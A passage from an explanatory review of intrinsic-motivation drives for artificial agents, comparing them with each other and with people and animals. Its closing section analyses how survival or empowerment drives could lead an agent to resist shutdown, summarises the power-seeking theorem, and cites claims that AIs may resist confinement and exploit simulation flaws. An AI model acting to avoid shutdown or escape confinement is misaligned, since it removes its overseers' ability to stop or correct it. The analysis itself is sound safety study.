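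The best simulated agents used representational empowerment to choose the level of detail and ordinary empowerment to choose what to change. On new tasks they scored 0.70 out of 1 for working out which properties affected which. The score fell to 0.38 when the level of detail was chosen at random, and to 0.51 when the changes were. Dai and colleagues conclude that the choice of representation matters roughly three times as much as the choice of action. In these scores, randomizing the level of detail caused a drop 1.7 times as large as randomizing the changes. When each criterion was replaced with information gain instead, the ratio was 2.6.

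This method reduces the designer's role but does not remove it. In the game with flasks, the agent chose from three levels of detail that the researchers had prepared. In another experiment, a language model generated concepts for simple grid games and goals for testing them, and the agent kept the concepts that helped it reach those goals. This agent succeeded in 47 to 48 per cent of new tasks, while a version that kept every reliable concept succeeded in 3 to 6 per cent.

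In one new environment, however, the agent had to place two pairs of objects next to each other, and every method succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. The language model had never proposed a goal involving the relation between two objects, so the selection rule had no basis for keeping the concept "next to", even when the language model suggested it.

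## How randomness and planning horizon change behaviour

In every demonstration, the world has a certain amount of randomness and the agent looks a certain number of steps ahead. Changing either can make an agent with the same drive and state representation do the opposite of what it did before. Randomness causes the most trouble for drives that reward surprise.

### A television with a remote control

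Suppose a room contains a television and a remote control with a single button. Each press brings up one of 16 channels at random. The best possible model gives each channel a probability of 1/16, so every press carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits of surprise. An agent driven by prediction-error curiosity receives 4 bits of reward per press indefinitely.

The room next door has a cupboard that always holds the same object, which could be any of 16. The agent doesn't know which, so its first look also gives a reward of 4 bits. If it then learns by counting what it sees, with a prior that counts as one observation, the second look gives 0.91 bits, the tenth 0.14 and the hundredth 0.01. A hundred looks give about 10 bits in total, compared with 400 for a hundred presses of the button.

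The two rooms rank differently under other drives. The one-button remote gives an agent only 0.83 bits of one-step empowerment, because the agent can only choose whether to change the channel. A remote with 16 working buttons would give it 4 bits, but no surprise once the agent had learned what each button did.

A curious agent can get trapped even in a world that isn't truly random. Burda and colleagues point out that lawful events can still be unpredictable to an agent with a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing information. They saw no such trap in their games, so they built one in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a single point for reaching it. Agents rewarded only with that point never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

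The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. These agents had a task as well as curiosity, so the test shows that noise can interfere with a task, but not whether an agent driven by curiosity alone would ever have left the television.

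An agent caught in a trap can still score well. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Each time the car leaves the maze and returns, the banks move to random places. A curious agent learned to keep driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, which earned points. As the score rose, the car covered much less of the maze. Someone who looked only at the score would have wrongly concluded that curiosity had taught the agent to rob banks.

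### Repairs and what they assume

To escape the trap, an agent has to distinguish what it hasn't learned yet from what it can never learn. Schmidhuber's learning progress method relies on the assumption that an agent can't keep getting better at predicting noise.

That assumption can fail in a simple version that measures improvement on one outcome at a time, because a model can get closer to the outcome it has just seen without learning anything general. Suppose a model predicts coin tosses, with tails as 0 and heads as 1, and its current prediction is 0.5. The coin lands heads, and the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. Its error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent gets a reward of 0.05. If the next toss is tails, the prediction drops to 0.495 and the agent gets a reward of 0.055. The agent keeps getting rewards for watching the coin, although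 the model never gets better at predicting it.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared this version with other drives on a 30 by 30 grid. In the learnable half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agents started at the border and took 35,000 steps, after which the researchers measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half. A model that guessed the midpoint for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07.

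| Drive | Final error on the learnable half, average of five seeds |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, computed from the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, computed from the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

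The prediction-error agent learned almost nothing about the learnable half. The one-step learning-progress agent did much better but was worse on average than moving at random, although two of its five seeds beat the worst random seed. Random movement was hard to beat here because no obstacles kept the agent out of the learnable half. Random network distillation avoided the trap when it used the agent's position but fell into it when it used the pixels, which again shows how much the state representation matters.

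Bhaskara and Wang's own drive, Curiosity-Critic, aims to reduce the model's errors on everything the agent has visited. Recomputing all those errors at every step would take too long, but most of them cancel when we add up the improvements over a whole training run. If the error on one cell falls from 7 to 5 to 3 to 1, the improvements are 2 + 2 + 2, which is the first error minus the last. The reward for a step therefore becomes

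reward = present error − error that would remain after training

A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the remaining error. If we measure error as surprise, the critic should learn to predict 4 bits for the television, which cancels the reward, and zero for the cupboard, which leaves the reward intact. The method assumes that the critic can learn how noisy a place is before the model finishes learning about the world. In the grid, the critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5 per cent of the true level after only 400 steps.

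Even so, the agent spent 29 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the noisy half, compared with 5 per cent for an agent given the true noise level. The critic also can't distinguish noise from a pattern that is too hard for the agent's model. Bhaskara and Wang regard ignoring such patterns as a good use of limited capacity, but an agent that does so will lose interest in things that a better model could learn. They have tested the method only in this grid.

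Mavor-Parker and colleagues separate noise from ignorance by having one network make two predictions: what the agent will observe next, and how much that observation is likely to vary by chance. For each pixel,

reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

If a pixel is randomly black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5. The squared error and the variance are then both 0.25, so with η = 1 the agent gets no reward.

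The tests used pairs of handwritten digits, small worlds with four or six rooms, and the games Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. In the two games, an added action replaced the next game image with photographs. With the photographs, agents using the method did much better than agents using ordinary prediction error, inverse dynamics or random network distillation. Without them, inverse dynamics and random network distillation did better than the method. In Bank Heist, the repaired agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly, which confirms that the earlier high score did not come from exploring.

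Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the network's estimates of noise may be unreliable for unfamiliar observations. This is a serious limitation for a curious agent, which spends much of its time looking for them. The repair also has its own settings, such as η, which the researchers set to 1 in the small worlds and 2 in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders.

Daniel Jarrett and colleagues took another approach in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022). After each event, their program gives the model a summary of what chance contributed, and rewards the agent only for the prediction error that remains. Once the model is given the channel, it can predict the picture, so the agent stops getting reward for watching television. The summary must leave out anything the agent could have learned to predict. If it also revealed what was in the cupboard, the agent would get no reward for exploring the cupboard.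 The program therefore trains the summary to be independent of the agent's situation and action, and the method depends on how well this training works.

The experiments used a grid world with several kinds of randomness and Atari games that sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The method explored better than the same algorithm without hindsight in hard games with repeated actions, and did about as well in Montezuma's Revenge when actions were not repeated.

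In most of these tests, researchers added noise that was easy to separate from the rest of the environment. Separating it would be harder on a busy street, because pedestrians are partly predictable. An agent that treated them as noise would stop learning about them, while one that attributed all its prediction errors to a lack of knowledge might watch them for ever.

### When noise attracts and when it repels

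Path-entropy agents can also seek noise, because their drive rewards unpredictable next states, with weight β. In their four-room environment with food in the corners, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room noisy, so that the agent jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. Agents with a larger β spent more time there. Agents with a discount factor γ closer to 1 spent less, because they gave more weight to the danger of not reaching food later. The same drive could therefore attract an agent to the noisy room or keep it away, depending on β and γ.

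A simplified calculation shows how this happens. An agent that chooses evenly among nine actions earns ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, per step. Suppose the noisy room adds 0.6 nats per step, roughly what β = 0.3 would give, but carries a 1 per cent risk of death at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a life in the quiet room is worth 2.2/(1 − 0.9) = 22 nats and a life in the noisy room 2.8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 25.7 nats, so the agent chooses the noisy room. With γ = 0.99, the values are 220 and 141, so it chooses the quiet room. The preference changes at about γ = 0.965.

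The cart and pole behaved similarly when the researchers made half of the track unreliable, so that the force the agent chose sometimes failed. With β = 0, the agent spent less time in the unreliable half as failures became more common. With β = 1, it spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate, which makes sense because a force that always fails is as predictable as one that always works. For some settings, the extra time in the unreliable half shortened the agent's life considerably. So although these agents generally avoid death, they can accept an earlier death in exchange for more unpredictability.

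The simulated quadruped also preferred a noisy half of its arena when β was larger, but it tended to avoid that half when the noise was strong enough to make it fall. Some path-entropy agents therefore seek noise and others avoid it, so we can't tell from a video of one agent how another will respond to noise.

### Looking further ahead

On the open 25-cell grid, an empowerment-seeking agent's preference for the centre depended on how far ahead it looked. Walls make this effect stronger. Suppose two rooms of three by three cells are joined by a single doorway cell, and the agent can move in four directions or stay still. The table shows its empowerment in the centre of a room and in the doorway.

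| Steps ahead | Centre of a room | Doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 bits (5 cells) | 1.58 bits (3 cells) |
| 2 | 3.32 (10) | 3.17 (9) |
| 3 | 3.46 (11) | 3.91 (15) |
| 4 | 3.81 (14) | 4.25 (19) |
| 8 | 4.25 (19) | 4.25 (19) |

An agent that looks one or two steps ahead has more empowerment in the centre of a room than in the doorway. At three or four steps, the doorway has more because both rooms are within reach. At eight steps, the two are equal, as all cells were on the open grid.

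Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, using skills and a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps. In an open grid, potential empowerment was highest in the centre. Adding walls with narrow openings to an eight-by-eight grid could move the peak to the openings, depending on the horizon. With γ = 0.5, a horizon of about two steps, the peak was at the opening in only one of the two layouts shown, while the other had peaks in the centres of its two halves. With γ = 0.95, or about 20 steps, the peak was at the opening in both.

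They explain that empowerment measures how much sooner an agent reaches a future state if it commits to one skill instead of picking a skill at random on each attempt. For example, an agent in a doorway might have one skill that always takes it into the left room and another that always takes it into the right room. It needs two attempts on average to enter a particular room if it picks at random, but only one if it commits to the skill for that room. This ratio gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the corner of a room, the choice between two skills usually has less effect on where the agent can soon get to.

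A long horizon can also produce behaviour that looks like planning. In another grid, the agent began at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top gave it access to more cells. With γ = 0.99, the agent fetched the key, then walked to the centre of the room. An agent whose horizon ended before the key would have had no reason to fetch it, and an observer might have called that agent aimless.

Researchers sometimes choose a short horizon because a longer one would take too much computation. To calculate empowerment exactly, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried every sequence of actions, so with five actions each extra step multiplied the work by five. Five steps required 3,125 sequences for each state, and ten would have required nearly 9.8 million. They stopped at five for this reason, and that short horizon may have kept their empowerment agent near one food source. Their path-entropy agent had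 a horizon of about 100 steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also used five steps for their empowerment agent in the four rooms, and it went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

### Comparing drives side by side

Because many conditions affect behaviour, a fair comparison should test several drives in several environments. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compares six drives: novelty, surprise, information gain, a simple form of empowerment, a version of path entropy, and a drive that rewards both rare states and states that lead to isolated regions. It uses five kinds of environment, with 50 environments of each kind and 100 states in each one. It measures how quickly the agents discovered every state, how accurately they learned the effects of their actions, and how evenly they spread their visits across states.

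The ranking of the drives depended on both the environment and the measure, as these examples show.

| Special feature | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Novelty, surprise and information gain discovered states about equally fast |
| A room that is easy to fall into | Novelty discovered states fastest |
| A room with many exits | Surprise and information gain gave more accurate models than novelty |
| A room where actions have random results | Agents seeking surprise or path entropy lingered there and spread their visits unevenly |

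How well novelty worked as a drive also depended on the shape of the environment. It was among the best drives when most of the states formed a straight line, but when they formed a branching tree, it was among the worst at discovering states and learning their connections. Novelty-seeking agents sometimes chose an action that they knew led somewhere rarely visited over one they had never tried, so they missed whole branches.

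Agents seeking empowerment explored poorly in every kind of environment. They had to learn what their actions did, whereas the agents that built bridges over lava had an exact model of their world. At first, they predicted the same outcomes for every untried action. Unexplored places therefore seemed to offer no control, so the agents stayed where they had already been. A demonstration that gives agents the correct model won't reveal this problem.

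Gruaz and colleagues repeated the comparison in 135 more kinds of environment. On average, information gain was best for discovering states and learning an accurate model, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. An agent that gave the two equal weight came close to the best result on all three measures. These results are much better evidence for a general claim than a single striking run, but they only cover exploration in small worlds where nothing could kill the agent.

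*From Curiosity to Competence* compares agents that seek novelty or information with agents that seek empowerment, or control over their environment, in settings with fatal hazards. It finds that they explore in distinct patterns and that an agent combining both motives explores better. The benefit of combining them is plausible because each motive can offset the other's weakness. A curious agent may step into a hazard to find out what happens, while an agent seeking control avoids death but may also avoid everything unfamiliar.

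A comparison can also depend on settings that only one of the drives has. The active-inference agent that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared with their path-entropy agent has a setting called precision, which determines how consistently it chooses the action it rates best. At a precision of 0.5, it visited both food sources in most of its lives and survived for 539 steps on average. At a precision of 10, it spent 99.8 per cent of its time at a single source and survived for 4,883 steps. It travelled between the sources less often than the path-entropy agent at every precision tested, so a convenient choice of precision doesn't explain why the path-entropy agent travelled more.

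The active-inference agent also needs a penalty for dying, and the researchers tried three values. With a penalty of zero and low precision, the agent rated being close to starvation above being well fed, and its behaviour was random and self-destructive. With a penalty of 1,382, the value that follows from how strong the agent's preference against death is supposed to be, it lived much longer but visited little of the grid and hardly varied its actions. The researchers used a penalty of 100 for their main results because the agent then both survived and explored.

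The paper acknowledges that 100 does not match the preference built into the rest of the agent's formula. It also says path entropy has "no parameter to tune", but path entropy has two, β and the discount factor, which the paper fixes at 0 and 0.99. In the noisy room, changing only those two values reversed a path-entropy agent's behaviour.

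## Comparing agents with adults, children and animals

Researchers have sometimes relied on analogy to claim that an agent resembles people. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), trained an agent to seek events that its model of a simulated room predicted badly. The agent first learned to predict the effects of its own movement, then paid attention to objects, and later gathered them together. The paper compares these stages to infants' developmental milestones.

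A simpler explanation is that the agent learned easy things first. Its own movement changed nearly every image it saw, while an object moved only if something pushed it. Many learning programs would go through the same stages in the same order, even if they had nothing else in common with a baby.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers first have to name the population they are comparing the agent with. Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* that novelty and uncertainty play different roles at different ages, so an agent that resembles adults may not resemble children. The agent and the people also need to be tested in the same environment, or researchers can't tell whether a difference in behavior comes from the agent or the environment. Researchers should choose their measure of similarity before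 they see the results, because any agent will resemble people in some respect.

Finally, the comparison has to include rival explanations that predict different behaviour. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* describes such an experiment. People who seek learning progress should turn away from a stimulus once they can learn nothing more from it, while people who seek novelty or choose at random would not necessarily do so.

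Even a fair comparison can support different conclusions. Suppose we track shoppers in a supermarket and find that those who spread their time over more aisles buy more of the items on their lists. The entropy of a shopper's position then helps us predict how successfully they shop. It doesn't follow that shoppers want high entropy, because the groceries they want happen to be in different aisles. If we moved everything on their lists into one aisle and they stayed there, we would know that entropy was not the cause. Even if some shoppers do enjoy wandering, a robot that maximises the entropy of its position would keep moving through all the aisles without buying anything.

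We should separate three inferences about a drive. A correlation can support the inference that the drive describes human behaviour. Showing that the drive causes human behaviour requires an experiment that changes the suspected cause, and showing that an agent with the drive will behave like a human requires testing an agent that has it.

### Visiting the same screens

Matusch and colleagues made an early attempt to measure resemblance to people. They recorded 26 agent-game pairings, about two billion steps in all, and afterwards calculated the entropy, information gain and empowerment of each record. Seven agents played each of three Atari games, and five played Minecraft. One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one learned from the game score. The rest used prediction-error curiosity or random network distillation, with or without the score.

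To compare the agents with human players, the researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of grey, and counted identical results as the same screen. They then calculated

overlap = screens that both players visited / screens that at least one of them visited

They also tried a second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which normally accounts for how often each screen appears. The table shows how strongly each quantity correlated with similarity to people.

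| Quantity | Similarity as overlap | Similarity from Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Matusch and colleagues concluded that intrinsic objectives may be more useful than task rewards for designing agents that behave like people. The second column supports this more strongly than the first, in which empowerment does no better than task reward. The results also depend on the formula used for the drive. The correlation between information gain and overlap fell from 0.79 to −0.36 when the researchers counted every repetition of an event instead of only distinct events.

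Two players can visit the same screens for different reasons. Suppose a game has a hall, a kitchen and a dark cellar. A person starts in the hall, fetches a lamp from the kitchen and uses it to find a chest in the cellar. A novelty-driven agent starts in the hall too, but visits the cellar and then the kitchen because it has seen neither. Both visit all three screens, so their overlap is 3/3. If we move the lamp to the hall, the person has no reason to enter the kitchen but the agent still does, and the overlap falls to 2/3. The original overlap could not distinguish the two motives because it ignores the order of visits and what the players did on each screen.

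The overlaps in the real data were tiny. The highest in each game was 3.5 per cent in Breakout, 1.2 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge, 0.4 per cent in Seaquest and 0.004 per cent in Minecraft. This is partly because the agents played for much longer, with 100 million frames per Atari game compared with about 250,000 from people. For example, an agent that saw all 1,000 of a person's screens and 99,000 others would have an overlap of only 1 per cent. Even so, a strong correlation with similarity doesn't mean that the agents were very similar to people. In Seaquest, the agent that acted at random had twice the overlap of the agent that learned from the score.

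The agent that did nothing also had a large effect on the correlations. It saw few screens, so it had both low entropy and little overlap with people. If we recalculate the correlation between entropy and overlap from the published values without it, we get much lower figures.

| Game | All seven agents | Without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 |
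| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, entropy separated the agents that moved from the one that didn't, but it barely indicated which moving agent was most like a person. With so few agents per game, all these figures are uncertain. Matusch and colleagues also did not know what instructions the human players had received. If the instructions were to score points, their play would be a poor standard for behaviour without a task.

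### Adults and children in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison. In the study, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played Crafter for up to 20 minutes. They watched a video explaining the controller but were given no goal and saw no score. The researchers also trained agents in the same game for a million steps each, with 13 seeds per type. One type had an entropy drive, and another had a novelty drive that the researchers treat as a form of information gain. A third received a reward for achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and a fourth acted at random.

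Adults did better than both types of intrinsically motivated agent on all five measures of exploration: achievements per episode, total achievements, breadth of achievements, depth of achievements, and share of the map covered. The novelty-driven agents matched the children on every measure except map coverage. The claim that agents explore less well than humans is therefore true for the adults in this study, but largely false for the children if we compare them with the novelty-driven agents, the better of the two types.

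The agents started with no knowledge of the world, while most of the people had played Minecraft and all of them knew what an axe is for. But each person took only a few thousand actions, fewer than the agents did. For the behavioural analysis, the researchers sampled 25 episodes from across each agent's training, including the early part when it often acted at random, so the comparison does not show how well the agents played by the end.

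The researchers then found that entropy and empowerment correlated with achievement scores in both adults and children, while information gain did so only in adults. An earlier version of the paper, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), reported that only entropy and empowerment correlated with progress in people generally, although it had the same numbers of adults and children. With 26 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one.

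These correlations also depend on how the researchers described the state. They reduced it to what was in the cell the player faced, what the player was carrying, and any increase in health, food, water or energy, so slightly different arrangements of trees didn't count as different states. They also removed all steps in which the player moved, to concentrate on attempts to change the world. Together, these choices left out where the player was, whether a monster was approaching from behind, and any skill in finding a route or running away. The reduced state also couldn't represent a wall behind the player, so these measures could not show whether people build shelters as the empowerment-driven Crafter agents did.

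Some of the correlation with progress may follow automatically from this description. A player who carries between zero and nine pieces of wood can have ten inventories. If the player can also make a pickaxe, there may be 20, which adds at most one bit of entropy. Achievements therefore tend to raise entropy even if the player has no interest in variety. The empowerment score has a similar problem because it is a sum over the states a player visited. A player who visits 200 states with one bit of control in each scores 200, while a player who visits 20 states with two bits in each scores 40.

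Information gain, by contrast, is an average per step. On the researchers' scale, trying something once scores ln 2, or 0.69, but trying it ten times scores ln 11 in total, or 0.24 per try. So a player who survives longer and repeats useful actions can have a lower average. This may help explain why information gain tracked progress less reliably than the other two measures, even if players valued information just as much.

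The results from the trained agents are a separate reason for caution about the third inference. Agents with an entropy drive scored lower on the researchers' measure of entropy than the other trained agents. They had maximised variety in a more detailed representation, where much of the variation may have been meaningless. Lidayan and colleagues didn't train an empowerment agent because the calculation was too demanding, so their data can't show whether such an agent would explore like the people whose progress correlated with empowerment.

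Players may also have set themselves goals. The researchers recorded what people said to themselves and found that children who more often stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per episode. The correlation was 0.8, but with only ten children, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. Children might also have talked about goals more because they were doing well. Still, a child who wants a pickaxe could produce high entropy and empowerment without seeking either.

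### Alchemy without meaning

The effect of knowledge is easier to isolate in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and can eventually make 720 elements by combining them. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 online players. It defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make, which is 83 for "human" and one for "alien". Players favoured combinations likely to produce empowering elements, and this preference predicted their choices better than a preference for rarely used elements.

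The players may just have wanted their combinations to work. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, and a failed combination provides no empowerment, so seeking success and seeking empowerment often lead to the same choice. To separate the two motives, the researchers compared each successful choice with another successful combination, and each failure with another failure. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, but its coefficient was 0.08, compared with 0.38 in the main analysis. The two analyses estimated empowerment differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a desire for success may account for much of the original effect.

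Brändle and colleagues then varied what players could know by making two smaller games with the same hidden rules. One had ordinary names and pictures, and the other had nonsense names and scrambled pictures. Nearly 100 people played each version. Empowerment predicted choices in the ordinary version but not in the scrambled one.

This is good evidence that knowledge of the world helped cause the players' choices, but weaker evidence that a drive for empowerment did. Scrambling the pictures would also prevent a player who wanted to make a solar cell or chicken soup from telling which elements might help. The researchers also paid people in both smaller games for discovering elements, so these players had a task reward.

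The researchers also ran several models on the original game. An empowerment-based model given the true rules discovered elements faster than people, while a model that favored rarely used elements was slower. An empowerment-based agent's resemblance to human players therefore depends on the information it has, and perfect information makes it less like them.

### Machines that children can control

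Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, tested preferences for control more directly. They showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of a star. One always produced the same size, another produced a small, medium or large star depending on the slot, and the third produced the three sizes at random.

Only the machine with matching slots gives its user any empowerment over the star's size, about 1.58 bits for three reliable outcomes.

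When participants had to make hats of particular sizes, adults chose a suitable slot 87 per cent of the time and children 56 per cent. Both groups mainly used the machine with matching slots, which shows that they understood which machine they could control. Their choice doesn't require a drive for control, because the task gave them a practical reason to use a machine that makes the right size on demand.

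A question about play comes closer to testing an intrinsic drive. When asked which machine they would keep to play with, 59 per cent of adults chose the one with matching slots. Among children, 31 per cent chose it for play, compared with 49 per cent for work, and their choices for play were spread almost evenly over the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. Empowerment thus describes the children's choices fairly well for work but poorly for play, where we would expect an intrinsic drive to matter most.

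Studies of infants offer better evidence that control can be rewarding in itself. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments in which three-month-old babies learned to kick when a ribbon connected one foot to a mobile above the cot. In related work, babies smiled and cooed when their actions reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect occurred regardless of what they did, so the difference must come from their control over it. It is harder to say whether babies seek empowerment in the formal sense, because that would also require them to prefer many controllable effects to one.

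### People also get drawn to novelty

Some people share curious agents' weakness for random novelty. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 57 people who moved between images by clicking on one of three disks. Six images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps. Another 50 worked like a television with a remote control. Two disks brought up another of these 50 images at random, and the third led back to the path.

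Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but everyone found the same one each time. The researchers randomly assigned its value for each person. People whose goal was worth 2 francs had reason to look for a better one, and their searches were as long in the last round as in the second. Some people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the random images, although they had nothing more to gain. More than half the participants later drew the whole path correctly, so poor memory of the route is not an obvious explanation.

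The random assignment supports the conclusion that the hope of a larger reward caused people to explore more. The conclusion that they were seeking novelty rests on a comparison of models. Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted models in which people seek novelty, surprise, information gain or none of these, and tested them on people whose choices they had not used for fitting. The novelty model predicted best, getting over 40 per cent of choices right in the first round and over 60 per cent in the last, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers say that it may summarise the data without reflecting how people think.

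The task matters too. *Novelty is not surprise*, which also found that novelty seeking best explained human exploration, suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if they had to make an accurate map. The winning model of Modirshanechi and colleagues combines a part that seeks novelty with a part that seeks money. An agent with only the novelty part would have no reason to return to the goal, so it would not behave like these people even if the full model described them perfectly.

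### Fish and flies

With animals, researchers can compare brain activity as well as behaviour, which gives them more ways to rule out a drive. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) models how young zebrafish respond to a striped pattern that moves as if a current were carrying them backwards. A fish normally swims to hold its position. If experimenters hold its head still, so that swimming no longer affects what it sees, it eventually stops swimming.

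Four standard curiosity drives failed to reproduce this stable switch to passivity in a simulated fish, but a new drive succeeded. It compares the agent's current model of the world with a fixed model from an environment where swimming works, and rewards the agent when the mismatch is large compared with the recent past. The agent's internal activity also accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in recordings from the brain cells of real fish. Keller and colleagues designed the drive with this behaviour in mind, so its success shows that such a drive can describe the switch, but a behaviour that played no part in the design would provide a stronger test.

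*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* avoids some of this problem by comparing 20 drives in one simulated fly body, with the same training for each. The researchers then put the agents into a virtual copy of an experiment in which real flies walked on a ball in the dark. In the real flies, activity in one brain region had weakly predicted which way a fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later.

The choice of drive explains part of the resemblance, because different drives produced clearly different behaviour. Some agents never turned, or turned in only one direction. Others matched the flies' average preference for left or right but lacked the internal signal that came before a turn. DIAYN, which learns a set of skills that a classifier can tell apart, much like the skills that exercise effective empowerment, matched the flies best overall. It also covered more of the differences between individual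 flies than the other drives did.

Some of the fly-like behavior also came from the designers. Each agent chose one of seven actions ten times a second, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming, but all 20 agents walked like flies because their leg movements came from recordings of real flies. DIAYN also rewards differences between skills, so some variety in turning follows from its definition. One of the 20 drives might match the flies by luck, so the match needs checking against new flies. The new flies should also be tested in other conditions, because the real flies walked in darkness, while the agents had trained among obstacles and smells. A drive that matches flies in darkness might not match a fly that has smelled food.

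## Whether sensible behaviour is evidence of safe behaviour

Behaviour is sensible if it suits the agent's situation, and safe if it does not harm people or prevent them from stopping the agent. Most of the experiments described above could not distinguish the two because there were no people in the environment. In Crafter, for example, an agent that gathers wood does not take it from anyone, and no one in the game wants to switch the agent off.

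A small change in an agent's surroundings could make sensible behaviour harmful. In the block world of Salge, Glackin and Polani, a flying agent destroyed the blocks in the middle of its world because they restricted its movement. If those blocks had been the walls of somebody's house, the same drive would have led it to demolish the house. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a more extreme case, in which a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible might dismantle our infrastructure, and even our bodies, to build more circuits.

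Avoiding death can turn into resisting shutdown in the same way. The path-entropy agent with five equally good actions and γ = 0.99 valued staying alive at about 161 nats. An agent that is switched off can't act, just like a dead one, so if its model of the world includes the off switch, it would lose the same 161 nats from a shutdown and 102 from a pause of 100 steps. The formula doesn't include who pressed the switch or why, so neither changes these losses. To avoid a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, the agent would give up 1.61 nats, which is all the variety in its actions for one step.

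A harmless agent and a dangerous one would both find food, avoid lava and collect useful materials. If we watch an agent do these things, we learn that it is competent, but not whether it is dangerous.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

Agents with no drive to keep their options open often do so too. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to permanent shutdown, and the right path leads to a hall with three rooms, where the agent can choose any room and stay there forever. We give each of the four final states a different reward, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up.

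There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on one of the rooms in the other 18, so the agent turns right in three-quarters of the possible tasks. With 99 rooms, it would turn right in 99 per cent of them. More of the places where the best reward could be are on the right, so the agent doesn't have to value survival or freedom to turn that way.

The theorem extends this to environments in which one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice leads to, plus more. If we shuffle any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice with more options as favour the other one.

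The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and the necessary symmetry, and that the agent observes the whole state and acts optimally. The version about final outcomes also assumes a very patient agent. Trained agents are rarely optimal, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. Designers also don't choose rewards by shuffling them. A designer who gives the highest reward for stopping on request has picked one of the 6 assignments that favour the left path. The theorem therefore doesn't predict what a particular agent will do, but it shows that an agent can avoid shutdown without a goal that sounds dangerous.

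We don't need the theorem to predict that an agent maximising its own empowerment will keep its options open, because that is its goal rather than a side effect. If it looks far enough ahead, it always turns right, since the hall offers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment and shutdown offers none. An agent that seeks information gain also turns right at first, but once it has learned everything about the rooms, it loses nothing by being shut down.

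### Wissner-Gross on confinement

Wissner-Gross's simulated disks "cooperated" and "played", but he told io9 in *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* that his theory predicts that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning that they may resist confinement. He also suggested that intelligence might come from the effort to take control of the world, whereas people usually imagine that a machine would become intelligent first and seek control later.

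His example was an early version of the balancing experiment, in which an agent riding a pogo stick "broke" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular way. Wissner-Gross compared this to an AI trying to escape from a box. The comparison is loose, because nothing in his description suggests the agent could represent a world outside the simulation. But the agent did find a flaw its designers had not intended it to use.

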